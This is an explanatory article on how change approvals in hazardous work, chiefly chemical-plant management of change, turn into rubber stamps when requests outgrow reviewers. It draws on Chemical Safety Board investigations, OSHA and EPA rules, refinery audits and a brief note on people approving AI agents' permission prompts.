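# Review fatigue and rubber-stamping when approval requests outgrow reviewers

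## What is a change approval, and when does it become a rubber stamp?

A change approval is a qualified person's decision that a proposed modification to hazardous work may go ahead. Chemical plants call the procedure for reviewing and authorising such modifications management of change (MOC). Universities and hospitals require similar approvals for experiments on people and for work with dangerous organisms, and some companies now require a person to approve actions that AI systems propose. In each case, the protection comes from someone reading the request closely enough to notice what is wrong with it. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without examining it closely enough to catch a serious fault, and reviewers may start doing this when requests arrive faster than they can read them.

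### Why the approval comes first

The person who wants a change usually knows their own part of the plant well, but the danger is often in another part. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes two such accidents from 1998 in its 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a storm cut the power and left a coking drum, a tall vessel in which tarry oil hardens into coke, partly full. The bottom flange felt cool and sensors outside the drum showed about 230°F, so the supervisor and operators, meeting without an engineer, decided that they could safely open it. Only the material next to the walls had cooled. When the crew lowered the bottom head, hot petroleum vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people. A heat-transfer calculation would have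 shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

Six weeks earlier, at a CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore, a chemist and an engineer planned to clear sludge from a reactor by adding water, even though a sample of the sludge had reacted with water in the laboratory and given off heat. After they went home, the day shift left a one-line instruction to use steam. The day supervisor meant a short burst, but the night crew injected steam continuously, and the reactor exploded and injured four people.

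Neither case was an emergency, and there was time to look into both more thoroughly. The CSB wrote that with an approval step in Baltimore, a technical manager would have reviewed the procedure and "may have detected its deficiencies". The CSB was right to write "may", because an approval step only puts the proposal in front of a second person, and whether problems are caught depends on how that person reviews it.

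### One change, from request to signature

In an invented example, a plant pumps a flammable solvent into a closed reactor at 10 cubic metres an hour, and filling takes three hours. A production engineer wants a larger pump that delivers 18 cubic metres an hour, which would save more than an hour on every batch. On the change form, she describes the change, its purpose and the new wiring, and includes the pump's performance data. Under safety and health, she writes "none, same solvent, same pipe".

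The form goes to a maintenance supervisor, who checks the foundations and seals, and to an electrical engineer, who checks that the motor is suitable for a flammable atmosphere. It then goes to a safety engineer, who asks what happens if an operator lets the reactor overfill. Either pump can exceed the pressure the vessel can withstand, so the vessel depends on a relief valve that opens at a set pressure and lets the excess out. He finds the old calculation for the valve, which can pass 12 cubic metres an hour. That is enough for the old pump but far too little for the new one.

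The reviewer sends the form back. The production engineer adds a larger relief valve, revises the drawings and the filling instructions, and resubmits, and this time the reviewer signs. He spent forty minutes finding and reading the calculation, but his signature would look the same if he had signed in five seconds without reading it.

### What the US rules require

For plants that hold listed chemicals above threshold quantities, or large amounts of flammable gas or liquid, this review is a legal duty under a standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The text is in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition of 29 CFR 1910.119. Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. It exempts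 a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification, so a new pump identical to the worn one needs no review. For anything else, the procedures must ensure that the employer addresses five matters before the change:

- the technical basis for the change (the pump's performance data);
- its impact on safety and health (the relief valve);
- modifications to operating procedures (the new filling time);
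- the necessary time period for the change (here, permanent);
- authorisation requirements (who has to sign).

The employer must also tell affected workers about the change and train them in it before start-up, and must update the plant's safety information and procedures to match.

Two related duties depend on change reviews. A process hazard analysis (PHA) is a structured team study of what can go wrong in a process and what prevents it. The rule requires the employer to update it at least every five years. In the invented plant, the PHA would list overfilling as a hazard and the relief valve as the protection, assuming the old pump is in use. Change reviews keep such assumptions true between updates. A pre-startup safety review (PSSR) checks that a process is safe to start after the crew has built a change. The employer has to do one when a modification is significant enough to alter the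 recorded safety information, as a new relief valve would be. Someone would then confirm that the installed valve matches the drawing before solvent enters the reactor.

Paragraph (l) does not specify how long a review must take, who must sign, or how many changes one person may authorise in a day. In guidance appended to the rule, OSHA suggests matching effort to risk. A checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approvals from operations, maintenance and safety. OSHA also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that they tend to become permanent without a monitored time limit.

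The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, meant to protect the surrounding community as well as the workforce. Its section on management of change, 40 CFR 68.75, lists the same five considerations in the same words, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024). In February 2026 the agency proposed to cut back several parts of that rule, and a law firm's summary from August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still describes the changes as a proposal. The duty to review changes would stay the same, because the numbered amendments in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) do not change section 68.75.

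The EPA's proposal would still change some requirements around management of change. It would delete the wording directing PHA teams to consider natural hazards and loss of power. It would also require an outside auditor only after two reportable releases within five years. One release is enough now, according to comments the CSB (2026) filed against the proposal. The EPA has also floated dropping outside audits altogether. The CSB's comments do not mention management of change either, but the audit provisions matter here because an audit is one of the few times an outsider might notice that a plant's approvals have become empty.

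### The same gate in research

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human subjects. Before a researcher enrols anyone, the board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and looks at how the researcher will obtain consent. It can approve the study, ask for changes or refuse it.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews research with biological hazards, including recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together in the laboratory. Its members judge whether the planned containment suits the organism and the procedure.

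An AI-planned experiment is a physical experiment whose design or next step an AI system chooses. A robot or technician runs it and the results go back to the system, which chooses again, so requests for approval can arrive roughly as fast as the instruments work. The unit of approval is what one signature covers, which might be a single action, a plate of samples, a plan, or a campaign (a series of related experiments run toward one objective within stated limits).

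### Approval rate and catch rate

Rubber-stamping means approving a request without properly examining it, whether or not the request is sound. If the safety engineer signs the pump request unread, he has rubber-stamped it even if the relief valve is large enough. If he reads the calculation carefully and misjudges it, he has made a different kind of mistake. One cause of rubber-stamping is review fatigue, a decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as the number of cases already reviewed or still waiting grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software version, "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Pressure to start up, or a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the request, can also lead to rubber-stamping, even without a backlog.

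The approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers approve, is nearly useless for detecting rubber-stamping, though managers who suspect the problem tend to look at it first. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Reviewer A rejects exactly those 30, while Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, so both have an approval rate of 97%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
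| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 30 of 30 | about 1 of 30 |
| Safe requests turned away | 0 | about 29 |

On average, B stops 30 × 30/1,000, or 0.9, harmful requests, and has about a 40% chance of stopping none. The two reviewers differ in their catch rate, the share of harmful or faulty requests that a reviewer stops. A's catch rate is 100%, and B's is about 3%.

A little algebra shows that the example is not a freak. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of safe requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

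rejection rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f.

If 3% of requests are harmful, a reviewer who approves 97% of all requests could be catching any share of the harmful ones, from none to all. A reviewer who catches none wrongly rejects about 3.1% of the safe requests, one who catches half wrongly rejects about 1.5%, and one who catches all wrongly rejects none.

The approval rate does limit how high c can be. A reviewer cannot stop more harmful requests than he rejects in total, so c can be no higher than the rejection rate divided by p. Someone who approved 99% of this pile would have rejected ten requests and could have stopped at most a third of the harmful ones. To calculate this limit, though, a manager has to know p, which requires examining the requests properly, and whether reviewers do that is what's in doubt. Where engineers drop their bad ideas before filing them, p may be tiny and an excellent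 reviewer will approve nearly everything. A rise in the approval rate over time is also hard to interpret, because it can happen when requests improve or when reviewers get more tired.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, approve 97% of its permission prompts. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software or instruments. Anthropic suspected from the approval rate that many users were clicking reflexively, but measuring how many dangerous commands people stop took a separate experiment.

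### Traces that do show a rubber stamp

The plainest evidence about the examination itself is an approval dated after the work. A signature given once the new equipment is running cannot have prevented anything, however much thought went into it, and the law requires the review to come before the change. CSB's *Williams Geismar Case Study* (2016) records such an approval in the history of the 2013 explosion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana. People may have discussed the change properly and done the paperwork late, but even then the signature was a formality, and nobody can check the conversation.

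Blank or contradictory checklist answers are nearly as strong a sign of rubber-stamping. If the pump form lists an 80% rise in flow but has "not applicable" in the box for effects on the relief system, whoever signed it did not connect the two answers. Sometimes the form contradicts what the signer knew. Before the 2005 explosions that killed fifteen workers at BP's Texas City refinery, supervisors knew of problems with a level transmitter and, the CSB concluded, still signed off equipment checks as if the checks had been done.

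Very short review times can be a sign of rubber-stamping. Forty approvals logged in ten minutes average fifteen seconds each, which is too little time to find a relief-valve calculation. But fifteen seconds may be plenty for a routine request that the reviewer has seen many times, so review times need a benchmark. A long review time doesn't show that anyone reviewed the request, because the form may have sat open on a screen for an hour unread.

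A careful rubber-stamper can avoid all of these by dating the form correctly, filling in every box and waiting a while before signing. Planted faults are harder to evade. Someone submits a request with a known serious fault, ensures that the work can't proceed even if it is approved, and records whether the reviewer stops it. When Anthropic replaced one prompt with a dangerous command in sessions with paid testers, fewer than one in seven testers refused it.

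Planting faults in many requests gives an estimate of a reviewer's catch rate, but the estimate is unreliable when few faults are planted. A reviewer who stops half of all serious faults has an even chance of missing any single planted one, so one miss is weak evidence against him. Stopping ten out of ten is stronger evidence of a high catch rate, because a reviewer whose true rate was below about 74% would do so less than one time in twenty.

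Very few organisations seem to measure their catch rate. Paragraph (l) does not require it, and planting faults takes effort and can feel to reviewers like entrapment. Ordinary audits measure compliance with the standard, and OSHA's guidance advises auditors to take a sample large enough to reflect it. But a plant can have every form complete and signed while its reviewers miss most of what they should stop. The CSB told the EPA that companies' internal audits often fail to identify systematic deficiencies, and pointed to Honeywell's plant in Geismar, which audited itself in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023 and had serious releases of toxic chemicals in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

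## What did Chemical Safety Board investigations find behind approved changes that went wrong?

The CSB's fullest account of an approved change that went wrong concerns the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a different site from Honeywell's in the same town. A heat exchanger burst there on 13 June 2013. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries, nearly all of them contractors working on an expansion.

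### The Williams valves

The plant made ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns separated propylene from propane, using heat from two heat exchangers called reboilers. Hot water ran through tubes inside each reboiler, and propane filled the shell around them. In the 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time and their pipes to the column stayed open, so the relief valve on top of the column also protected the reboilers.

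The hot water carried tar that gradually clogged the reboilers' tubes, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. Williams calculated that one reboiler could heat the column alone, and in 2000 its managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including both reboilers. Crews could then shut off one reboiler and clean it while the other ran. But closing a reboiler's valves also cut it off from the relief valve. If liquid propane collected inside and someone turned on the hot water, the liquid would expand with no outlet.

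According to CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), Williams installed the valves during a shutdown that lasted from 4 January to 20 February 2001. Staff did the pre-startup safety review (PSSR) on 1 February, but nobody opened the management of change (MOC) review until 2 March. The MOC received final approval on 6 April, about six weeks after the plant began running with the new valves. The two reviews were also in the wrong order, so the PSSR had no approved change to check the valves against.

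One MOC covered all six exchangers. The operations, maintenance, technical, environmental, safety and project engineering departments each worked through a checklist, and their managers ticked "yes", "no" or "n/a". One question was whether the valves needed a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position so that nobody can move it casually. The reviewers answered that no seal was necessary, but sealing the right valves open would have kept the path to the relief valve clear.

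The reviewers also answered that the existing operating procedures were adequate. The plant had no procedure for switching these reboilers, only a generic one from 1996, which assumed that the process fluid ran inside the tubes. Here it ran outside them, so an operator who followed the generic steps could have heated a closed shell. The reviewers decided that the change did not need a process hazard analysis (PHA), and they ticked either "yes" or "n/a" when asked whether the equipment met the relevant codes. The CSB concluded from their answers that they had focused on paperwork and maintenance for the new valves, such as updated records and inspections, and had not considered how the valves would affect the rest of the process.

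The pre-startup safety review form had 21 questions and an instruction to circle the answers. Staff left blank the questions on whether anyone had completed a process hazard analysis, whether operators had been trained, and whether the relief valves were lined up with the block valves sealed open. They wrongly answered "yes" to whether procedures for the new equipment were available. Managers approved the form in that state.

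### Twelve years of later checks

The mistake did not have to last, because people looked at these reboilers again and again over the next eleven years.

| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | PHA | The team considers what happens if the valves are shut and expects only a minor upset. It asks for the drawings to show the valves. |
| 2006 | PHA | The team sees that the reboilers may lack pressure relief and recommends locking open at least one valve on each. |
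| 2008 | Contractor's study of relief valves | The engineer reports the missing protection and emails a Williams project engineer. Williams opens no new action, expecting the 2006 recommendation to deal with it. |
| January 2010 | Closing of the 2006 recommendation | Williams marks it complete, having sealed open a valve on the running reboiler only. |
| 2011 | PHA | The team lists seals on both reboilers as a safeguard and rates overpressure "improbable". |
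| May 2012 | Update of the drawing | A records coordinator emails that only the reboiler in service has a seal. Managers accept the 2011 recommendation as complete. |

Two of these checks found the hazard, but the follow-up failed. The 2006 team had set out to examine pressure relief, and the 2008 contractor studied only that. The person leading the 2006 study believed that both reboilers ran at the same time, so sealing both open seemed natural. In practice one stood idle, and staff had little reason to leave an idle vessel open to the process, so they sealed only the other one open.

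Adding the seal was a change that required a management-of-change review and a pre-startup safety review, and a walk out to the equipment would probably have exposed the error. Williams did neither review, and the CSB thought the most likely reason was that key operations staff did not realise the rule applied. The 2011 team then took the word "complete" in the tracking system as evidence that the seals were in place, and nobody on the team checked the valves.

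The seal was also a weak choice of protection. According to industry figures the CSB cites, a car seal fails about one in ten times it is needed, compared with about one in a hundred for a relief valve.

In February 2012 crews serviced the second reboiler, filled it with nitrogen and left it on standby. Over the next sixteen months propane got in, perhaps through leaking valves. Liquid propane expands when heated, so a cubic foot weighs 30.89 pounds at 77°F but 20.22 pounds at 187°F, the temperature of the hot water. A shell about 65% full (20.22/30.89) at 77°F would therefore be full at 187°F, and any further warming would raise the pressure steeply.

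On the morning of 13 June 2013 the water flow dropped, and an operations supervisor suspected that the running reboiler had clogged. He looked for the operations manager to discuss switching over, could not find him, and went back to the unit. At 8:33 he probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. About three minutes later its shell, which had a working limit of 300 pounds per square inch, burst at between 674 and 1,212 pounds per square inch. An operator working nearby died at the scene, and the supervisor died of his burns the next day.

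### One reviewer at a time, or all of them together

Before the accident, a Williams change form was put in a green folder and passed from desk to desk. A technical employee told the CSB that this took a long time, and that a reviewer with a question had to go and find whoever had seen the folder earlier. Often the answer raised another question, and the reviewer had to go looking again. Serial review therefore discourages questions, because a reviewer in doubt can either spend an hour tracking down colleagues or tick the box and pass the folder on, perhaps trusting one of the other five signers to catch any problem.

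After the accident, Williams had a review team with members from every department discuss each MOC in one meeting. The employee favored the new system because everyone hears each answer, and an answer to one person often prompts a question from another. The group can also decide during the meeting that a change needs a full PHA. The CSB lists multidisciplinary group review among its lessons for the industry, but not among the case study's five formal recommendations, and says only that a group "can assist in identifying hazards".

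That caution is justified because the evidence for the new system consists of what Williams staff told investigators and similar advice in an industry handbook. Nobody counted how many bad changes the plant stopped before and after. Group reviews had also failed at the plant before. The 2001 PHA team missed the danger, and the 2006 team found it but misunderstood how the reboilers ran. Reviewing changes as a group helps only if someone in the group knows the relevant fact or is willing to check it.

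Meetings do make overload easier to see, though. Suppose each of six departments needs twenty minutes to review a change and thirty changes arrive in a week. Each department then has ten hours of review to do under either system. An overloaded reviewer working from folders can keep up by signing faster without anyone else noticing. A meeting requires all six reviewers to be free for the same ten hours, so overload soon shows up as a queue or as an agenda that allows two minutes per item. The CSB does not report how many changes the new team reviews or how long it spends on them.

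### Texas City: trailers, a drum and a missing signature

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen people and injured 180. It began when operators overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. Liquid escaped through the relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects discharges, which had a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which a nearby idling vehicle probably ignited. Everyone killed was in or around trailers that housed workers for maintenance on another unit.

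BP's rules required an MOC for each of those trailers. In September 2004 staff filled in the form for the first, a double-wide mobile office. The checklist asked whether it would stand within 350 feet of a process unit, and they correctly answered yes. They were then supposed to use a workbook to analyse the explosion risk to buildings, but nobody on the team had been trained to use it, according to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Instead they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse.

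Contractors moved in that November. Two of the review's actions were still open when the explosion happened, and the superintendent never gave the required authorisation for the change. Early in 2005, nine more trailers arrived in the same area without any management-of-change (MOC) review. Users of the workbook were supposed to treat such a cluster as a single building, because the risk grows with the number of people inside, but with only one form completed, nobody added up the occupants.

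The blowdown drum had a similar history. In 2003 inspectors found heavy corrosion on the outside and could not safely examine the inside, where some of the plates that helped separate liquid from vapour had collapsed. The refinery put the drum back into service without an MOC to establish whether it still worked as designed. The water supply meant to cool hot discharges had been out of action for about two years, also without an MOC. In 1997 the refinery had replaced the drum and stack, a major modification that under company policy required conversion to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. After the explosion, BP managers told the CSB that this had been a replacement in kind. The policy had no exemption for replacements in kind, and investigators found no record that anyone had relied on one at the time. The CSB also found that the refinery had misapplied the MOC policy in changes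 to the splitter tower that overflowed.

Most of this evidence shows reviews being bypassed rather than rubber-stamped, since most of these changes never reached the signature stage. The first trailer comes closest to rubber-stamping, because the team completed the form but skipped the analysis it was meant to document. Even there, the problem was a lack of skill, and the team would have had the same trouble with the workbook if they had been given a free week. The start-up also went ahead without a PSSR, which would have required managers to confirm that nonessential people had left the unit and neighbouring units.

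### Torrance: an old approval used again

The CSB also found a poorly checked approval behind an explosion on 18 February 2015 at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, which wrecked an electrostatic precipitator, a device that removes dust from exhaust gas with an electric charge. The refinery had idled another unit for maintenance and wanted to depart from its normal procedure. Managers reused a 2012 authorisation for a similar departure. The CSB found that they had not done enough hazard analysis to confirm that the conditions assumed in 2012 still held. Flammable vapour flowed backwards through the idle unit into the precipitator and ignited.

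Reusing an approval is tempting for a busy organisation because it takes minutes, while a new analysis may take days. Reuse also extends the approval to new work without anyone deciding that it should. Managers in 2012 had approved one job under one set of conditions, and in 2015 their approval was reused for a second job under different conditions. Reuse can be sound if somebody first lists the conditions that made the original job safe and checks that each still holds.

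### Was it culture, or too much work?

The CSB traced the failures at Williams to a weak safety culture. It found that managers had accepted a late management of change review and an incomplete pre-startup safety review, and that fieldwork sometimes started before approval. It reached a similar conclusion about Texas City. Telos, a consultancy that surveyed the refinery's workforce, had warned of a "check the box" mentality, and the refinery's top manager summarised Telos's findings for supervisors six days before the explosion.

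The CSB's argument that weak safety culture caused the poor reviews at Williams is partly circular, though its conclusion may well be right. The CSB defines safety culture by the quality of a company's safety programmes and how well people carry them out, so it uses the poor reviews as evidence of the weak culture that it says caused them. An overloaded but conscientious department could leave the same blanks on a form as an indifferent one. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many changes each manager was handling in March 2001 and how long each spent on this one, and the case study doesn't include either figure.

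The form's timing is evidence against a backlog as the reason for the late approval. When reviewers fall behind, people submit forms before the work and get them back after it. At Williams, nobody opened the form until ten days after the shutdown ended, so it cannot have been waiting for a reviewer. The engineers who should have filed it may have been overstretched during the shutdown, but the project had been funded since the previous year, so it was no surprise.

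The reasons the CSB listed for the failure of the trailer reviews at Texas City include poor training for the people leading hazard studies, unclear responsibilities in the maintenance organisation, and a lack of checks on completed MOCs, but not the number of changes awaiting review. The CSB was willing to consider fatigue and short staffing, which it examined closely among the operators starting the unit.

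Two details at Texas City do bear on capacity. The refinery had 122 trailers on site in 2004, and BP found after the explosion that most of its mobile offices had been installed without a management of change (MOC) review. People may have been unwilling to do a hazard study for so many trailers, though convenience or ignorance of the rule would explain the missing reviews just as well. The unit also lacked a relief valve study that should have existed by 1993. In 2002 a project team found that it was still missing and that budget cuts had delayed it to the end of 2004. Partly because the team didn't have that study, it rejected an option to connect the blowdown drum to a flare. A shortage of engineering effort did weaken this safety decision, but the shortage came from budget cuts, and there is no sign of a surge in requests.

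The Chemical Safety Board did not attribute the accidents at Williams, Texas City or Torrance to reviewers having too many changes to examine. This is weak evidence that overload played no part, because investigators cannot report a workload that nobody recorded, and the Williams approval was already twelve years old when the reboiler burst.

The CSB asked Williams to assess its culture regularly, track measures that include the quality of MOC reviews, and have an outside expert assess its safety programmes at least every three years. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* shows that it closed the first recommendation in June 2017, after the plant had surveyed its staff, drawn up seven actions, shared the results and adopted a procedure for repeating the survey every five years. Those steps might improve reviews, but they would not reduce the number of forms a manager has to handle.

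### The changes that nobody investigates

The CSB investigates accidents, so it sees only the approvals that preceded one. Suppose it examined 25 accidents that followed a change and found blank answers on 20 of the forms, or 80%. That looks damning, but its meaning depends on how common blanks are on forms for changes that did no harm. Let a be the share of accident forms with blanks and b the share of all forms with blanks. Then a form with blanks is more likely to precede an accident than a complete form by a factor of

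(a ÷ b) ÷ ((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)).

If 80% of the forms for changes that led to accidents had blanks, the importance of that figure depends on how common blanks are across all forms. If 10% of all forms have them, a change with blanks on its form is 36 times as likely to lead to an accident as one without (8 ÷ 0.22), and blanks are a serious warning. If 80% of all forms have them, blanks predict nothing. Accident files can provide the first percentage but not the rate across all forms. Likewise, even if overloaded reviewers had handled every fatal change, that would mean little at a plant where every reviewer was always overloaded.

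The Williams case contains a small example of the missing comparison. The same completed form authorised valves on six heat exchangers, and the explosion came from one of them. If the supervisor had opened the propane valves before the hot water that morning, the change would have gone well and no investigator would have read the approval.

One well-documented accident can show how a lethal fault gets past a full set of signatures. Estimating how often this happens, or whether it happens more when requests pile up, requires a sample of ordinary approvals, most of them harmless, and a count of how many requests each reviewer was handling at the time. The forms for harmless changes are usually still on file, and auditors are the people most likely to read them.

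## What do plant safety audits find when change requests pile up?

H2tools' *E.25*, a short teaching example on a hydrogen safety website, describes a large site with several process units where a single manager oversaw about 100 management of change (MOC) reviews a month. The manager was also directly responsible for several other parts of the site's safety system and deeply involved in the rest. An audit found that staff had approved several changes after making them. Neither the manager nor the others interviewed seemed much concerned. Late approval had apparently been normal for years, and people generally believed that a review was satisfactory if the paperwork was complete.

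H2tools gives no review times, but the load can be estimated. Reading 100 requests would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, 67 hours at 40 minutes each (the time the safety engineer spent on the hypothetical pump), and 200 hours at two hours each. A full-time month is about 160 hours. If the manager could spend one week in four on change requests, each request would get 24 minutes.

The manager may not have read every request, and the number of requests may not explain the late approvals. Staff who think complete paperwork is enough would probably approve changes late even with ten requests a month.

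### Five hundred changes a quarter

Irving Oil's refinery in Saint John, New Brunswick, generated about 500 management of change requests (MOCs) a quarter, which is typical for a refinery of its size. The figure comes from *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog’s Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014), a conference paper by two consultants and two refinery employees, who are frank about the refinery's faults.

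A request at Irving passes through eight steps. An initial approver agrees that the idea is worth developing and decides whether it needs a formal risk assessment. The owner of the change then selects its type, and the type determines which of 28 kinds of specialist will review it. The specialists comment on the risks, the owner turns their comments into an action plan, and a final approver decides whether to go ahead. The owner then carries out the change and closes the request.

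Owners often chose the wrong type, or only one type where several applied, so the form could go to the wrong reviewers. In the invented plant, a pump request with the wrong type might never have reached the safety engineer who found the relief-valve calculation. Sometimes staff deliberately did not send requests to people they knew might object. *Auditing MOC* (2018), a conference talk based on several years of audits, also lists the choice of reviewers as a recurring problem. Its example is sound-induced vibration in pipes, a hazard that staff may never have heard of.

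Even when a form went to the right person, that person might have been too busy. A few experts reviewed most of Irving's changes, and Tew and colleagues wrote that this overload can cause "rubber stamping" and a backlog. This is their judgement as practitioners, and they give no count of rubber-stamped forms.

The load on particular reviewers matters more than the total, as a hypothetical example suggests. If a refinery has 500 changes in a quarter and each needs six reviewers for twenty minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours. That is about the working time of two people, which the refinery could probably find. But if one expert has to review 300 of those changes at forty minutes each, that takes 200 hours, or nearly two-fifths of a 520-hour quarter, on top of an ordinary job.

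Some of the failures happened after a reviewer had found the problem. Owners often ignored the action plan, and in many cases they did not address reviewers' concerns. Final approvers sometimes signed changes that had no action plan or that carried risks reviewers had marked as intolerable. *Auditing MOC* likewise notes that an expert's comment does not automatically become a tracked action. A plant could therefore make faulty changes even if its reviewers spotted every serious fault.

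At Irving, some temporary changes also stayed in place for long periods after their approval expired. A reviewer might reasonably accept a bypassed alarm for a weekend while an operator watches the gauge, but nobody will watch the gauge for a year. *Auditing MOC* points out that a change approved for a short time may not be acceptable indefinitely.

Faulk and Costa da Fonseca (2023), in *MOC 102*, asked plant managers whether they had noticed "backsliding", complacency or "just going through the motions" once their system was running. The question suggests the two consultants expected their audience to recognise the problem, but it doesn't show how common it is.

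### Did the electronic system improve review?

After Irving moved from paper to software in 2011, staff could see where each request stood, which Tew and colleagues call one of the system's greatest advantages.

Reviewers had an electronic checklist, but it was optional and they usually did not use it. The software also let owners skip the action plan and leave out the type of change. When Irving moved from paper to software, it changed little in the procedure itself and assumed that people would use the new tools. Tew and colleagues concluded that the paper system had failed because of "the lack of accountability and enforcement", and the software did not provide either.

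They give no turnaround times from before and after 2011, so there is no evidence that forms moved faster either. The evidence supports only the claim that tracking improved. *Auditing MOC* warns that electronic routing can remove human interaction and leave each expert reviewing alone, as the green folder did at Williams.

Irving planned to require staff to fill in the checklist and the type of change, and to stop a form from advancing until they had finished the required steps. This would at least give auditors a record of what each reviewer had considered. But a hurried reviewer can tick a compulsory box almost as quickly as skip an optional one, as the departments at Williams showed, and compulsory steps take more of the busiest experts' time.

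Irving also planned to train technical staff in each area to lead formal risk assessments, because the refinery had too few people trained to do so and was hiring consultants. Tew and colleagues wrote while these changes were under way and report no results.

### Overdue actions at BP's refineries

Published counts of overdue follow-up work are easier to find than counts of overdue change reviews. The best source is the 2007 report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker Panel after its chair, James Baker. BP set up the panel at the CSB's urging after the Texas City explosion to examine safety at its five US refineries.

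In mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 open action items from hazard studies, audits, incident investigations and similar work. Almost 32% of them, about 750, were past their target dates. This figure measures how often BP was late in acting on its own reviewers' recommendations, not how many changes went unreviewed. Audits of individual refineries found similar delays in the actions from hazard studies.

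| Refinery | Year | Actions from hazard studies |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | 1998 | 44% not completed on schedule |
| Texas City | 2001 | 9% of all recommendations still open, and 15% of those past due |
| Carson | 2002 | More than 60 open for over three years |
| Toledo | 2004 | Seven open for ten years |
| Carson | 2005 | About 200 open, three of them overdue |
| Texas City | 2006 | Eight of 29 units with safety actions open for over two years |

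BP had closed some actions that were not finished. In 2002 auditors at the Cherry Point refinery reported gaps in fire-water system testing. In 2005 a new audit team found the same gaps and noted that staff had closed the earlier finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". Staff had also closed a finding about car seals, the valve locks that misled everyone at Williams, after the inspection department said it would check them, but the auditors found no record of the checks.

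The Carson refinery marked some audit actions as closed once it had a plan for them, before carrying it out. In November 2006 Indiana's state safety regulator alleged that BP's Whiting refinery had not addressed three findings from a 2003 audit, although the refinery's tracking data indicated that it had.

BP periodically cleared its overdue items, but the Panel found that the lists then began to grow again because nobody had dealt with the causes. Workload may have been one of them. The Panel concluded that head office had overloaded refinery staff with too many initiatives, and that this may have undermined safety. It did not measure how many hours the initiatives took or connect them to particular late actions.

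The Panel's evidence on change reviews is more mixed. Its consultants examined management of change at the refineries, but did not include change reviews among the twelve weaknesses they considered significant across the company. The list did include late action items, which they found at all five refineries. The consultants worked from samples, so the reviews may still have had problems.

They did blame inadequate change reviews, among other causes, for a near miss at Whiting. Several relief valves there had rupture disks beneath them, which are thin plates that burst at a set pressure. Pressure had built up between the disks and the valves, where it could have stopped the disks from bursting when they should. Operators had recorded higher pressure than intended at seven of eight positions in their quarterly logs over the previous two years.

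### What the usual measures miss

According to OSHA, sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise workplaces with strong safety management, have tracked the numbers of overdue, approved and open MOCs and the number performed each month. All four measures count forms, so a carefully reviewed change counts the same as one signed without being read. The table adds other measures that plants use or that auditors could calculate.

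| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open MOCs | Requests arriving faster than staff finish them | Forms that reviewers signed unread |
| Age of open MOCs | Old requests hidden in a steady total | Whether the old requests are the dangerous ones |
| Share approved after start-up | Reviews that came too late to prevent harm | Prompt but careless approvals |
| Share classed as emergency | Staff using the fast route to avoid a full review | Whether the emergencies were real |
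| Share of sampled MOCs that followed the procedure | Missing signatures, blank answers | Wrong answers |
| Share of actions past due | Known problems that nobody has fixed | Actions closed before the work was done |

Rubber-stamping improves several of these figures. Suppose two plants each receive 100 requests a month. Reviewers at the first sign everything within a day, while those at the second read each request and have thirty waiting at the end of the month. A manager comparing only open requests would question the second plant's performance.

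The share of change requests approved after start-up has a different weakness, because it can omit the worst cases. Irving cancelled or closed some requests because crews had already made the change. Those requests never received an approval date, so a count of late approvals would not include them.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, proposes measuring the share of changes that went through the management-of-change (MOC) procedure before the work began. The formula in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) divides the number of MOCs by the number of MOCs plus the number of changes that bypassed the procedure. Suppose a site makes 100 changes and completes a form before the work for 80 of them, afterwards for 15 and never for 5. The result is 95% if auditors count every form, but 80% if they exclude the late ones, as the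 stated aim requires. The site in the H2tools case could have scored well if auditors had counted every form.

Emergency changes are also hard to interpret. Irving expects staff to finish the normal requirements for an emergency change, or reverse it, within 24 hours. Some people used the label to get quick approval for changes that were not emergencies, and colleagues found it difficult to stop a change once it was under way. Tew and colleagues say there is no correct number of emergencies, so they look at individual cases when the trend rises. A rise might mean that staff are avoiding a slow queue or that more equipment is breaking.

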